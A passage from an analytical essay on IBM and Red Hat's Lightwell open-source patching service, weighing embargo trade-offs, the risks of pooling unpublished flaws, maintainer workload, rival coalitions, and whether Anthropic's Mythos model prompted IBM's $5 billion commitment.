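|---|---|---|
| The bank can get a fix | Day 17 | Day 4 |
| The public can get a fix | Day 17 | Day 48 |
| The bank finishes installing it | Day 80 | Day 67 |
| Time the bank stays unpatched after the fix is public | 63 days | 19 days |

The bank gains a lot, but everyone else waits 31 days longer. During that time, anyone who finds the flaw independently can attack non-members who could otherwise already have had a patch. The example assumes the volunteers would have needed only two weeks on their own. If they were overloaded and would have taken six months, Lightwell would help non-members too, by supplying a fix the volunteers wouldn't have to write.

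A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Mythos Preview built Windows exploits by comparing compiled programs from before and after a patch, and Lightwell's customers get the source code as well. Any organisation can subscribe to the Network, including one that an attacker controls. If a fix reaches the Network even a day before its public release, such a subscriber could have a working exploit while most of the world has no patch. Red Hat could avoid this by releasing each embargoed fix to the Network and upstream at the same time, but neither company has described such a rule.

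Guijarro's defence is that users have the same choice as with Linux, where they can buy support or wait for the free patch. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Java library vulnerabilities* that a company outside the programme gets the fix from the public release, whenever disclosure allows. The comparison with Linux is fair for backports of published fixes, since everyone can already see those flaws, but weaker for unpublished ones, because users can't decide whether to pay for protection against a flaw that IBM is keeping secret.

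theCUBE Research, which was otherwise favourable, warned that IBM had to avoid appearing to "privatize open source security" and asked whether smaller firms would get the same fixes. A partial answer came in August, when IBM and Red Hat offered Lightwell free to universities and non-governmental organisations, as I-Connect007 reported. This doesn't help a small business, or the volunteers who wrote the code.

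### A store of unpublished flaws

A clearinghouse gathers confirmed flaws, proof that they can be exploited, and the software versions that large companies run. An attacker would otherwise have to find these piece by piece. A thief who copied the collection could exploit each flaw until its fix was installed. Every new member adds people who could leak some of it, and membership has not been limited to one industry since the general opening in October.

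Removing names from the reports reduces the harm, since a thief would know that somebody runs version 2 but not who. Patching quickly helps more. If Red Hat fixes a flaw in a day and members install the patch within two weeks, most of the collection would soon stop being useful against members, though it would still be useful against non-members until the public release.

Some maintainers doubt that secrecy is still worth the trouble. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote on a security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws (quoted in Tarreau, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Another participant agreed with the assumption.

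This doubt is in tension with the fear of theft. If anyone with a good model can find the same flaws, a stolen list saves an attacker only some time and money, but an embargo doesn't protect anyone for long either. If the flaws are hard to find again, the embargo works and the list is worth stealing. The evidence so far is mixed. Other researchers have independently found some of the flaws on Anthropic's list, but few of the findings Anthropic has published have turned up in real attacks. Early access is worth much only if the flaws are hard to find again, and in that case IBM has to guard its store of them against theft.

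### More work for the maintainers

By late April, before Lightwell existed, Stanley's projects were struggling. The coordinator wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports. These projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, and every private report needs people who can discuss it outside the project's public channels.

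A clearinghouse could make this worse by sending maintainers more flaws, each with a deadline and a request for secrecy. Some will refuse the secrecy, as the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, did in 2025 by no longer accepting embargoes. LWN reported that security issues were taking several hours a week, which the maintainer considered unsustainable for an unpaid volunteer. The curl project now asks people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. If Red Hat found such a flaw in curl, it would have to choose between following the project's rule and giving clearinghouse members a head start.

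Duffy replied that Red Hat brings fixes as well as reports and knows how to work with volunteers. Each project has its own conventions, such as how large a change may be and how to describe it, and some close any report that seems machine-generated. Duffy compared careless AI contributions to a chef who blends random things from the fridge and serves the result untasted. Choosing and checking the changes is the hard part, and Red Hat intends to do it before maintainers see anything. It is also targeting lesser-known libraries that companies rely on, whose maintainers may have had little help so far.

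Many of Lightwell's patches shouldn't create work for the volunteer maintainers, because a backport of a fix they have already released gives them nothing to review. Only new flaws that still exist in the current version create work upstream. A good patch for one of these can save the maintainers hours, but they still have to decide whether it is the right fix. If they choose a different one, Red Hat must either switch its customers to it or maintain a fork, which is the burden the banks were paying to avoid.

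Badani told The Stack that Red Hat doesn't want to own forks while it waits for slow maintainers, and that it might join more projects to speed them up. That could give some projects the paid developers they lack, but it would also give Red Hat more influence over software it didn't write, on behalf of customers who pay for a say in the priorities. If a project has no maintainer left, someone has to maintain the fork anyway, and Red Hat is better placed to do that than eleven banks.

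### Rival clearinghouses

The argument for a single intermediary is weaker if there are several. On 16 June, less than three weeks after IBM's announcement, Poireault (2026) reported in *Chainguard, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* on Athena, a coalition led by the software security company Chainguard. JPMorganChase and BNY, both early adopters of Lightwell, had also joined Athena.

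Athena also calls itself a clearinghouse. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June. It removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches, which addresses the complaint about workload. But it rebuilds affected projects as hardened versions before public disclosure, so the objection about early access applies to it too.

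The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, started a third effort, Akrites, with a shared team for responding to security incidents and a standard disclosure process. Akrites' launch letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, lists IBM, Red Hat, Chainguard, Anthropic, OpenAI, JPMorganChase and Citi among the companies taking part. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites planned to begin accepting reports of AI-found vulnerabilities that month.

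IBM and Chainguard are therefore competing for customers while cooperating in Akrites, and JPMorganChase belongs to all three efforts. The bank evidently doesn't consider any of them sufficient. Unless Lightwell, Athena and Anthropic share their findings, the two volunteers could receive three reports of the same missing size check, each with a different patch. Badani admitted to The Stack that groups would duplicate work for a while, and expected a "shakeout" to leave two or three of them.

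### Customers who can't install the fixes

According to the post for Red Hat, a certified fix within 24 hours is little use to an organisation that needs six to nine months to put a patch into production. Hellekson said in the RedMonk interview that plenty of customers couldn't use the service yet, because joining would only lengthen a backlog that was already months long.

With the 45-day embargo in the example, an organisation that needed six months to install the patch would remain unpatched for about four and a half months after the flaw became public. It would get the same head start of about six weeks as any other member, but to avoid exposure after disclosure it would have to install the patch before the embargo ended. Hellekson advises companies to reconsider how they work if patching takes them more than a couple of weeks.

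Backports should shorten the wait. A patch that changes one check in version 2 needs less testing than a move to version 4, and the bank's programmers don't have to rewrite code that depended on the old behaviour. The bank still has to test and approve the patch, then restart the payment system. If Lightwell delivers hundreds of such patches a month, testing may become the bottleneck.

Hellekson's post recommends that companies join the Network first, then automate tests and approvals, and only then move to the Clearinghouse. Red Hat stands to benefit from this advice because it sells consulting and training for the automation step, but the advice also discourages companies from buying the more exclusive service before they can use it. IBM and Red Hat have also brought in the security company Palo Alto Networks for virtual patching, which blocks attacks in network traffic before they reach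 the flawed program. For the unpacking library, a rule might reject any compressed file whose stated size is too small for its contents. The flaw would remain, and an attacker might get a file past the rule, but the bank would have more time to fix it.

### What Lightwell has fixed so far

IBM has published three figures, each of which counts something different.

| Date | What IBM counted | Figure |
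|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | Repaired packages in the catalogue at launch | More than 6,500 |
| About three weeks later | Open-source patches available to customers | More than 7,500 |
| 6 October 2026 | Previously unknown flaws fixed in Java libraries | More than 400 |

The middle figure, 7,500 packages, comes from IBM's quarterly earnings call. Millward repeated it on 27 August and noted that it leaves out another 30,000 packages in IBM's and Red Hat's own products. WatersTechnology's *IBM’s ‘multi-billion-dollar opportunity’ securing open-source software* presents the 7,500 as the work of Lightwell's first three weeks. But if they include the 6,500 packages from launch day, Red Hat must have prepared those earlier. IBM expects the catalogue to grow from thousands of packages to millions.

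If Red Hat fixes the missing size check in 30 old versions of the library, it has 30 repaired packages but has removed only one flaw. The first two figures therefore show that Red Hat can produce the large number of backports that customers with pinned versions need. They don't show how many different flaws the patches fix, or how serious those flaws are.

The October figure is more relevant to the fear of models like Mythos, because it counts flaws that nobody had reported before. Four hundred is substantial next to the 629 patches that Anthropic had recorded by November for its own reports to maintainers. But Anthropic counts fixes that the projects have released, while IBM counts fixes that Lightwell has made. IBM hasn't said how many of the 400 the original projects have accepted.

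The companies also didn't name the libraries, publish the severity ratings or give a time frame, as Pogorelec points out. Some secrecy is unavoidable if the public fixes aren't ready, but IBM could have given totals by severity without endangering anyone. IBM also calls the same 400 findings both "vulnerabilities" and "bugs". The two counts can differ widely, as curl's maintainers found with the reports from Anthropic's scanner. Red Hat's engineers may have been stricter, but outsiders can't check.

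A patch in a repository protects a bank only after the bank installs it, and Hellekson himself says many companies take months. None of the three figures counts installations. To show that Lightwell has reduced risk, IBM would have to report how many members installed each fix before the flaw became public and how long non-members waited for theirs.

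## Whether Mythos caused the investment

Companies had been running old, unpatched open-source software for years before IBM offered to fix it for them. Explaining why IBM acted in May 2026, Krishna called Mythos "the critical triggering factor". He could have meant four things, and each implies something different about what IBM would have done if Anthropic had never announced the model.

| What "trigger" could mean | What would have happened without Mythos | Evidence for | Evidence against |
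|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause: Mythos was enough by itself | IBM never launches Lightwell | IBM had no earlier interest in the idea | IBM had considered it before, or also needed something else |
| Timing: Mythos determined when IBM acted | IBM launches Lightwell later | Work began suddenly after 7 April | IBM approved the budget or signed up banks before 7 April |
| Demand: Mythos made customers want the service | IBM could build Lightwell but would have few buyers | Customers came to IBM after Mythos, and then paid | Customers were already asking, or don't buy |
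| Justification: Mythos explained a decision IBM had made for other reasons | IBM launches Lightwell at the same time and cites something else | IBM had a finished plan before 7 April | IBM's plans changed after 7 April |

Some of these explanations are compatible. Mythos could have led IBM to invest sooner by frightening IBM's customers, and IBM could then have used the model's fame in its publicity. But if Mythos was only a justification for the investment, it didn't affect the timing.

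### What IBM had before Mythos

Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, told RedMonk that before Mythos, Red Hat had begun setting up automated scanning of its own products and a way to move the results quickly through its engineering teams. The number of vulnerabilities was also rising before the model appeared. Red Hat knew how to staff and run this work for software it sold, and Lightwell extended it to software that nobody supported. The earlier scanning shows that Red Hat had some of the necessary tools and processes, but not that it planned to sell a repair service for other software.

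Krishna later said on the July earnings call that IBM had considered such a service too (Benzinga's *Transcript*, 2026). He said open-source projects are good at fixing their latest version and perhaps the one before, but they move on about every six months, while companies tend to run a valuable application for seven to ten years. IBM had wanted to fill that gap, but five years ago it would have needed experts in every piece of software and a separate set-up for building each one, and it wasn't clear that the service would make money.

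AI tools made the investment more practical. Krishna said IBM had used them to build "kind of a factory" that can patch and test open-source code even where the company has no human expert. He had made a broader version of this point to Masters of Scale in June, saying that IBM's software developers were about 40% more productive than two years earlier, so the company could now make products it could not have afforded to make three years earlier.

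Krishna's statements are strong evidence that Mythos was not the sole cause. He told Masters of Scale that "it wasn't just Mythos". He also said that IBM could not have promised good patches for any open-source program without current AI tools, which makes those tools a necessary condition, but nothing he has said shows that Mythos was necessary too.

Krishna's account of IBM's earlier interest suits the company because it makes IBM look prepared, and he didn't say when IBM had studied the market or how seriously. But he gave this account to investors who had just heard him credit Mythos with creating the opportunity, and it weakens that claim.

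Lightwell also does not depend on Mythos as a tool. In June, IBM joined Daybreak, a partner programme for OpenAI's security models, and announced that Lightwell would use those models alongside other companies' models.

### From an essay to a service in seven weeks

Better coding tools explain why IBM could offer Lightwell by 2026, but not why it did so in late May. According to Krishna, productivity had been rising for two years, so the timing needs a more sudden cause.

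IBM's first published response to Mythos, the essay of 9 April, does not mention a repair service. In it, Thomas, the head of IBM's software business, called restricting access to powerful systems an understandable instinct, but argued that scrutiny usually improves security more than concealment does. He warned against leaving the understanding of such models to a few companies, and wanted AI models themselves to be more open. This position suits IBM, which earns money by helping customers use many companies' models.

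Seven weeks later, IBM announced a service that depends on sharing unpublished flaws within a closed group. Thomas was writing about AI models, while Lightwell deals with ordinary software, so the two positions don't strictly contradict. Still, an executive who already had the Clearinghouse in mind would probably have written a different essay, or at least allowed for some secrecy. One passage does anticipate Lightwell's business model. Thomas argued that when the basic technology is open, companies compete on reliability, trust and expertise, which are what Lightwell's subscribers pay for.

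Krishna's prepared remarks to investors on 22 April, published by IBM (2026), didn't mention Mythos or a repair service for open-source software either. He said AI was increasing security risks, but the product he offered in response was Concert, an existing IBM program that looks for vulnerabilities and automates their repair. Companies seldom reveal unfinished products to investors, so it means little that he didn't mention a new service. The omission of Mythos matters more, because in the same part of the July call he credited its release with creating a market worth billions of dollars. If IBM had already seen the model that way in April, he would have had good reason to say so.

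The later accounts from inside the company also describe a quick start. In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*, Krishna (2026) wrote on 14 July that teams at IBM and Red Hat had "quickly mobilized" after the introduction of Mythos. He had a reason to stress speed, because he admitted in the same letter that IBM had moved too slowly elsewhere. Hellekson told RedMonk, in an interview apparently recorded around the start of the summer, that he had been working 18-hour days on Lightwell for several weeks. His more casual remark fits a project that became urgent in the spring, but people also work long hours at the end of a project that began much earlier.

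IBM was discussing the idea with the US government during the same weeks. Krishna told Axios he believed some officials wanted the private sector "to step up with an answer like this". This gave IBM another reason to hurry, since the White House had not yet decided on its own response and a company with a working proposal could hope to influence it. Krishna's remark is consistent with IBM having thought of Lightwell after 7 April, but also with Mythos having affected only the timing, by making officials suddenly willing to hear an old proposal.

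Chainguard's coalition, Athena, appeared less than three weeks after Lightwell, and the Linux Foundation's Akrites followed soon after. Athena included large banks, and Chainguard would have struggled to assemble it in under three weeks just to answer IBM. All three organisations were more likely responding to the same pressure, which counts against the view that IBM was simply carrying out an old plan on schedule. But that pressure could have come from the general progress of AI as well as from Mythos.

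IBM had also just become better placed to offer the service. In mid-March it completed its purchase of Confluent, whose business is built on the open-source program Kafka, and it had bought HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, the year before. In July, Krishna cited both purchases as reasons IBM could do this work. They help explain why the company was ready in the spring of 2026, but in the July letter Krishna dated the start of the work from Mythos.

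Knowing when IBM approved the budget and when it first discussed the service with the banks would nearly settle whether Mythos caused the investment. IBM gave neither date in its May announcement and said only that it had "already begun collaborating" with eleven financial companies. Budget approval in February would show that Mythos came too late to start the project, while approval in late April would be good evidence that Mythos prompted it.

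At least two of the eleven companies were already IBM customers. In the April remarks, Krishna had named Visa as a long-standing client for software and data work, and Royal Bank of Canada as one that was modernising its mainframes, the large computers that banks use for transactions. It is more plausible that IBM signed up all eleven within seven weeks if its sales staff were already talking to them about other things.

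Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. If Mythos did set the timing, and IBM would otherwise have waited for an on-trend model that was as good at writing exploits, it would have announced Lightwell in about December 2026 instead of May. The delay could also have been much shorter, because GPT-5.5, which the public could use by June, might have caused enough alarm by itself.

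### Worried customers and paying customers

Krishna told investors in July that Mythos had "accelerated the discovery of security vulnerabilities for clients" and that this created a multi-billion-dollar market for IBM and Red Hat. When an analyst asked how large the market was, he said it was too early to tell but it might be $5 billion, $10 billion or $15 billion.

The best evidence that the demand came from customers is Badani's account of companies that asked Red Hat for help after gaining access to Mythos. But Badani sells the product, and didn't say how many customers asked or when.

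Companies also needed patches for old software long before Mythos, and vendors such as TuxCare were already selling them. Mythos could have made the problem feel more urgent, because a security manager who had asked for money for years could now point to a model that wrote exploits in hours.

Sales would be a better test than executives' recollections. According to Benzinga, Krishna said that access to the repaired packages would cost a million dollars a year, and that IBM would measure itself by how many hundreds of clients it signed up over the first months. The eleven early adopters don't settle this, because IBM described them in May as collaborators who would help shape the service and didn't say whether they were paying.

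Krishna expected demand to spread quickly, and told Axios on the day of the announcement that the project would expand beyond the financial sector in days or weeks, not months. Lightwell Network opened to every kind of organisation six weeks later, but the Clearinghouse, the main part of the original announcement, took more than four months. The delay may have come from IBM's caution about sharing secret flaws more widely, so it isn't clear evidence of weak demand.

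The results that IBM (2026) published on 21 October, the first to cover a period when Lightwell was on sale, give no separate revenue figure for it. Red Hat's revenue grew by 11%, the same rate as in the previous quarter, but even a successful launch would hardly have changed that rate. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*, put Red Hat's revenue at around $8 billion a year, or $2 billion a quarter. A hundred companies each paying $1 million a year would have brought in $25 million over the full quarter, a little over one percentage point of growth. Companies that signed up in September would have added almost nothing.

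Bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, would show demand sooner. Kovar (2026), in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*, reported that Red Hat's bookings growth had returned to the high teens in percent. Krishna linked this to companies modernising their applications and running AI on Red Hat's OpenShift platform. The total may include Lightwell contracts, but there is no way to tell how many. There is good evidence that Mythos worried IBM's customers, but IBM has not yet shown how much they will pay because of it.

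### The July revenue warning

Krishna has been open about IBM wanting to make money from Lightwell. He called it "not altruistic" in June, and his July letter described it as a way to take advantage of an "unprecedented opportunity". IBM makes a small exception by giving universities and non-governmental organisations free access. The profit motive is consistent with Mythos being the trigger, because a company that sells protection has more to gain when its customers feel less safe. The two explanations would conflict only if IBM had been about to launch the service anyway.

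The same worries seem to have hurt IBM's other sales. In the letter of 14 July, Krishna warned investors that revenue had grown by only 1% in the second quarter. He mainly blamed large customers, who had spent their budgets on servers, storage and memory before prices rose and had put off buying IBM's mainframes and the software that runs on them. He added that clients had been "distracted" by fast-changing cybersecurity concerns across the industry. The letter didn't link this to Anthropic, but Millward later wrote that reports about the security abilities of one of the company's models had distracted the customers.

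IBM's shares fell by about 25% that day, which Fortune (2026) called the company's worst single-day decline ever. On the earnings call a week later, IBM cut its revenue growth forecast for the year from more than 5% to between 4% and 5%. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, put the reduction at more than $600 million. Lightwell would need over 600 subscribers paying a million dollars each to replace that revenue within a year.

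Krishna didn't say how much of the shortfall came from the distraction, though the delayed purchases clearly accounted for more of it. The alarm about Mythos may therefore have cost IBM more in its first months than Lightwell earned, but this is unproven. A company that only wanted a good sales story would not have expected that outcome.

IBM also can't have announced Lightwell to distract investors from the shortfall. It announced the project on 28 May, and Krishna wrote in the warning that customers had moved their spending in the last few weeks of June. IBM could have noticed earlier that customers were preoccupied with security, and offering help would have been a sensible way to get their attention back.

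By July, though, Lightwell was useful for reassuring investors. In the letter, Krishna admitted that IBM had failed to adapt in time, then introduced Lightwell as evidence that the company could still innovate quickly. Readers should take that purpose into account when using the letter as evidence of what happened in April.

### Mythos as a public explanation

IBM has long announced large sums to show what it considers important. James Governor, the RedMonk analyst who interviewed Hellekson, recalled that the company used to promise billions for Linux or electronic business as a way of "putting a marker down", and thought Krishna was using "a bit of the old playbook". Such an announcement needs a reason that people outside the industry can understand. In May 2026, Mythos was a better reason than a backlog of patches for old Java libraries, because it was famous and had alarmed banks and governments.

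Governor also believed that the approach had worked, because the share price rose on the news. The rise was small: IBM's shares were up 2.66% on the day, according to Benzinga's *What's Going On With IBM Stock Thursday?* (2026), while a fund that tracks large American technology companies was up 1.56%. Benzinga thought the improved mood across the sector explained more of the gain than any news from IBM. Lightwell might account for the difference of about one percentage point between IBM and the fund, but gaps of that size between a company and its sector are common on an ordinary day. In any case, we can't tell from the rise what IBM's managers had hoped for when they approved the project.

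If Mythos had been only a justification, IBM would have needed a finished or nearly finished plan before 7 April. The scanning at Red Hat and the earlier look at the market fall well short of such a plan. The essay by Thomas and the April remarks are also evidence against one, since both would have been good occasions to prepare the public for it. Mythos was certainly useful in presenting Lightwell, but there is little evidence that this was its only role.

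IBM's press release mentioned Mythos only as an example of a wider trend. If the company had chosen the model as a cover story for the investment, the press release would have been the obvious place to use it.

### How much of the $5 billion was new

Even if Mythos did bring Lightwell forward, the extra spending it caused may be much less than $5 billion. Axios reported that the 20,000 engineers were all current employees who would work on the project full-time, and that part of the $5 billion was for them. IBM would have paid most of them anyway, though they would have done other work.

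Divided equally among the engineers, $5 billion is $250,000 each. But IBM hasn't said how many years the commitment covers or how large the engineers' part is, and the sum looks very different depending on both:

| Part of the $5 billion that pays for engineers | Per engineer per year, over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $250,000 | $83,000 | $50,000 |
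| Half of it | $125,000 | $42,000 | $25,000 |

Twenty-five thousand dollars a year would not pay for a full-time engineer in most of the countries where IBM works. So either the commitment lasts only a year or two, it leaves out much of the engineers' pay, or many of them spend only some of their time on Lightwell.

The price of the service makes the last of these more likely. If an engineer costs IBM $100,000 a year on average, which is a guess and probably low for the United States, 20,000 engineers cost $2 billion a year. IBM would need 2,000 subscribers at $1 million each to cover that, and Krishna was hoping for hundreds. IBM may charge more for the Clearinghouse than for the basic subscription, and companies often accept losses on a new product, but losses of that size would be hard to miss in IBM's accounts.

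Some of the engineers may also be doing much the same work as before. The tasks IBM listed in May include maintaining open-source projects, assessing reports and writing patches, which IBM and Red Hat already did for their own products. If the 20,000 engineers include the people who look after the 30,000 packages in those products, part of the commitment is work the companies were already doing. IBM hasn't said whether the figure includes them.

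The company's later statements don't clear this up. IBM repeated the $5 billion figure when it launched the service on 8 July, and Krishna repeated it in the letter six days later, but neither gave a period or a breakdown. In the letter's next paragraph, he was much more specific about quantum computing, writing that IBM planned to invest more than $10 billion over five years in research, equipment, manufacturing, acquisitions and work with partners, and would contribute $1 billion in cash to a new factory.

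IBM's forecasts for free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and bought its equipment, are the best public check on new spending. In April, before it announced Lightwell, IBM expected free cash flow to grow by about $1 billion in 2026. It kept that forecast in July, after announcing Lightwell and lowering its revenue forecast, and in October raised it to growth of more than $1 billion. James Kavanaugh, the chief financial officer, told investors in July that taxes, interest, equipment and larger stocks of hardware were holding cash flow back, but he didn't list Lightwell among those costs.

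An extra billion dollars spent on Lightwell in 2026 would have cancelled all the growth that IBM expected in April, unless the company saved as much elsewhere. IBM had planned another $1 billion of savings for 2026, and by July it was ahead of that plan. Some new spending on Lightwell could therefore be hidden in these totals, and more may follow in later years. But IBM is unlikely to have spent several billion dollars of new money on the project in 2026. The decision that Mythos set off that spring was probably mostly about what thousands of existing employees should work on.
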